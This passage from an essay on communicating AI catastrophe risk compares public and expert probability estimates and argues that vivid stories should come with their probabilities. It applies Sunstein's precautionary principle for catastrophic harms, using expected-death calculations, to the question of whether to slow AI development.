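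Audiences also differ, and even one audience may overestimate one risk and underestimate another. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That looks much more pessimistic than the expert medians, although "somewhat likely" is vague. Yet members of the public put the chance of the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at only 35%, while experts put it at 62%. An accurate message could therefore calm people about extinction and alarm them about the smaller disaster. A communicator can use an icon array for one audience and a percentage for another, but the probability, outcome and deadline should be the same for both.

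The last objection is that people underreact to dangers they have never experienced, and that only a vivid story will move them. SmarterArticles describes people who read Hubinger's warning and soon afterwards asked a chatbot to draft an email. This is weak evidence of underreaction, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would hardly change the risk. Still, the research on rare events suggests that indifference is a problem, and vivid stories may be a good remedy. That justifies telling the story, but not leaving out its probability. Opponents of a slowdown who tell vivid stories, such as one about a child who dies because a medicine AI would have discovered came too late, should also have to say how likely that is.

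### Precautions against a catastrophe

A government can act on a catastrophic risk without the public being terrified. In work published in 2006 and 2007, Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms only. In its most modest form, governments should take the expected harm of a catastrophe seriously even when the catastrophe is very unlikely. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than their expected loss. The strongest form is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Governments may follow it when probabilities are unknown, if it doesn't cost too much.

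Estimating expected deaths makes the disagreement among experts less of an obstacle, even if we count only the eight billion people alive today. A 0.1% chance of extinction over a century means 8 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million. Either figure would justify spending a great deal on precautions that work, although the two imply very different personal risks.

Sunstein also counts the harm precautions do, including any benefits they delay, so a high estimate of risk doesn't by itself show that slowing AI down is right. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one.

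If the probabilities are as unreliable as the sceptical essay claims, Sunstein's principle could call for more caution, because its strongest form is meant for that situation. The essay's comparison with aliens shows the limit of this reasoning. Without some evidence that the worst case could happen, governments would have to guard against every disaster anyone can imagine. A communicator who wants a precaution should therefore present the evidence for the danger and the cost of the precaution along with the probability estimate.
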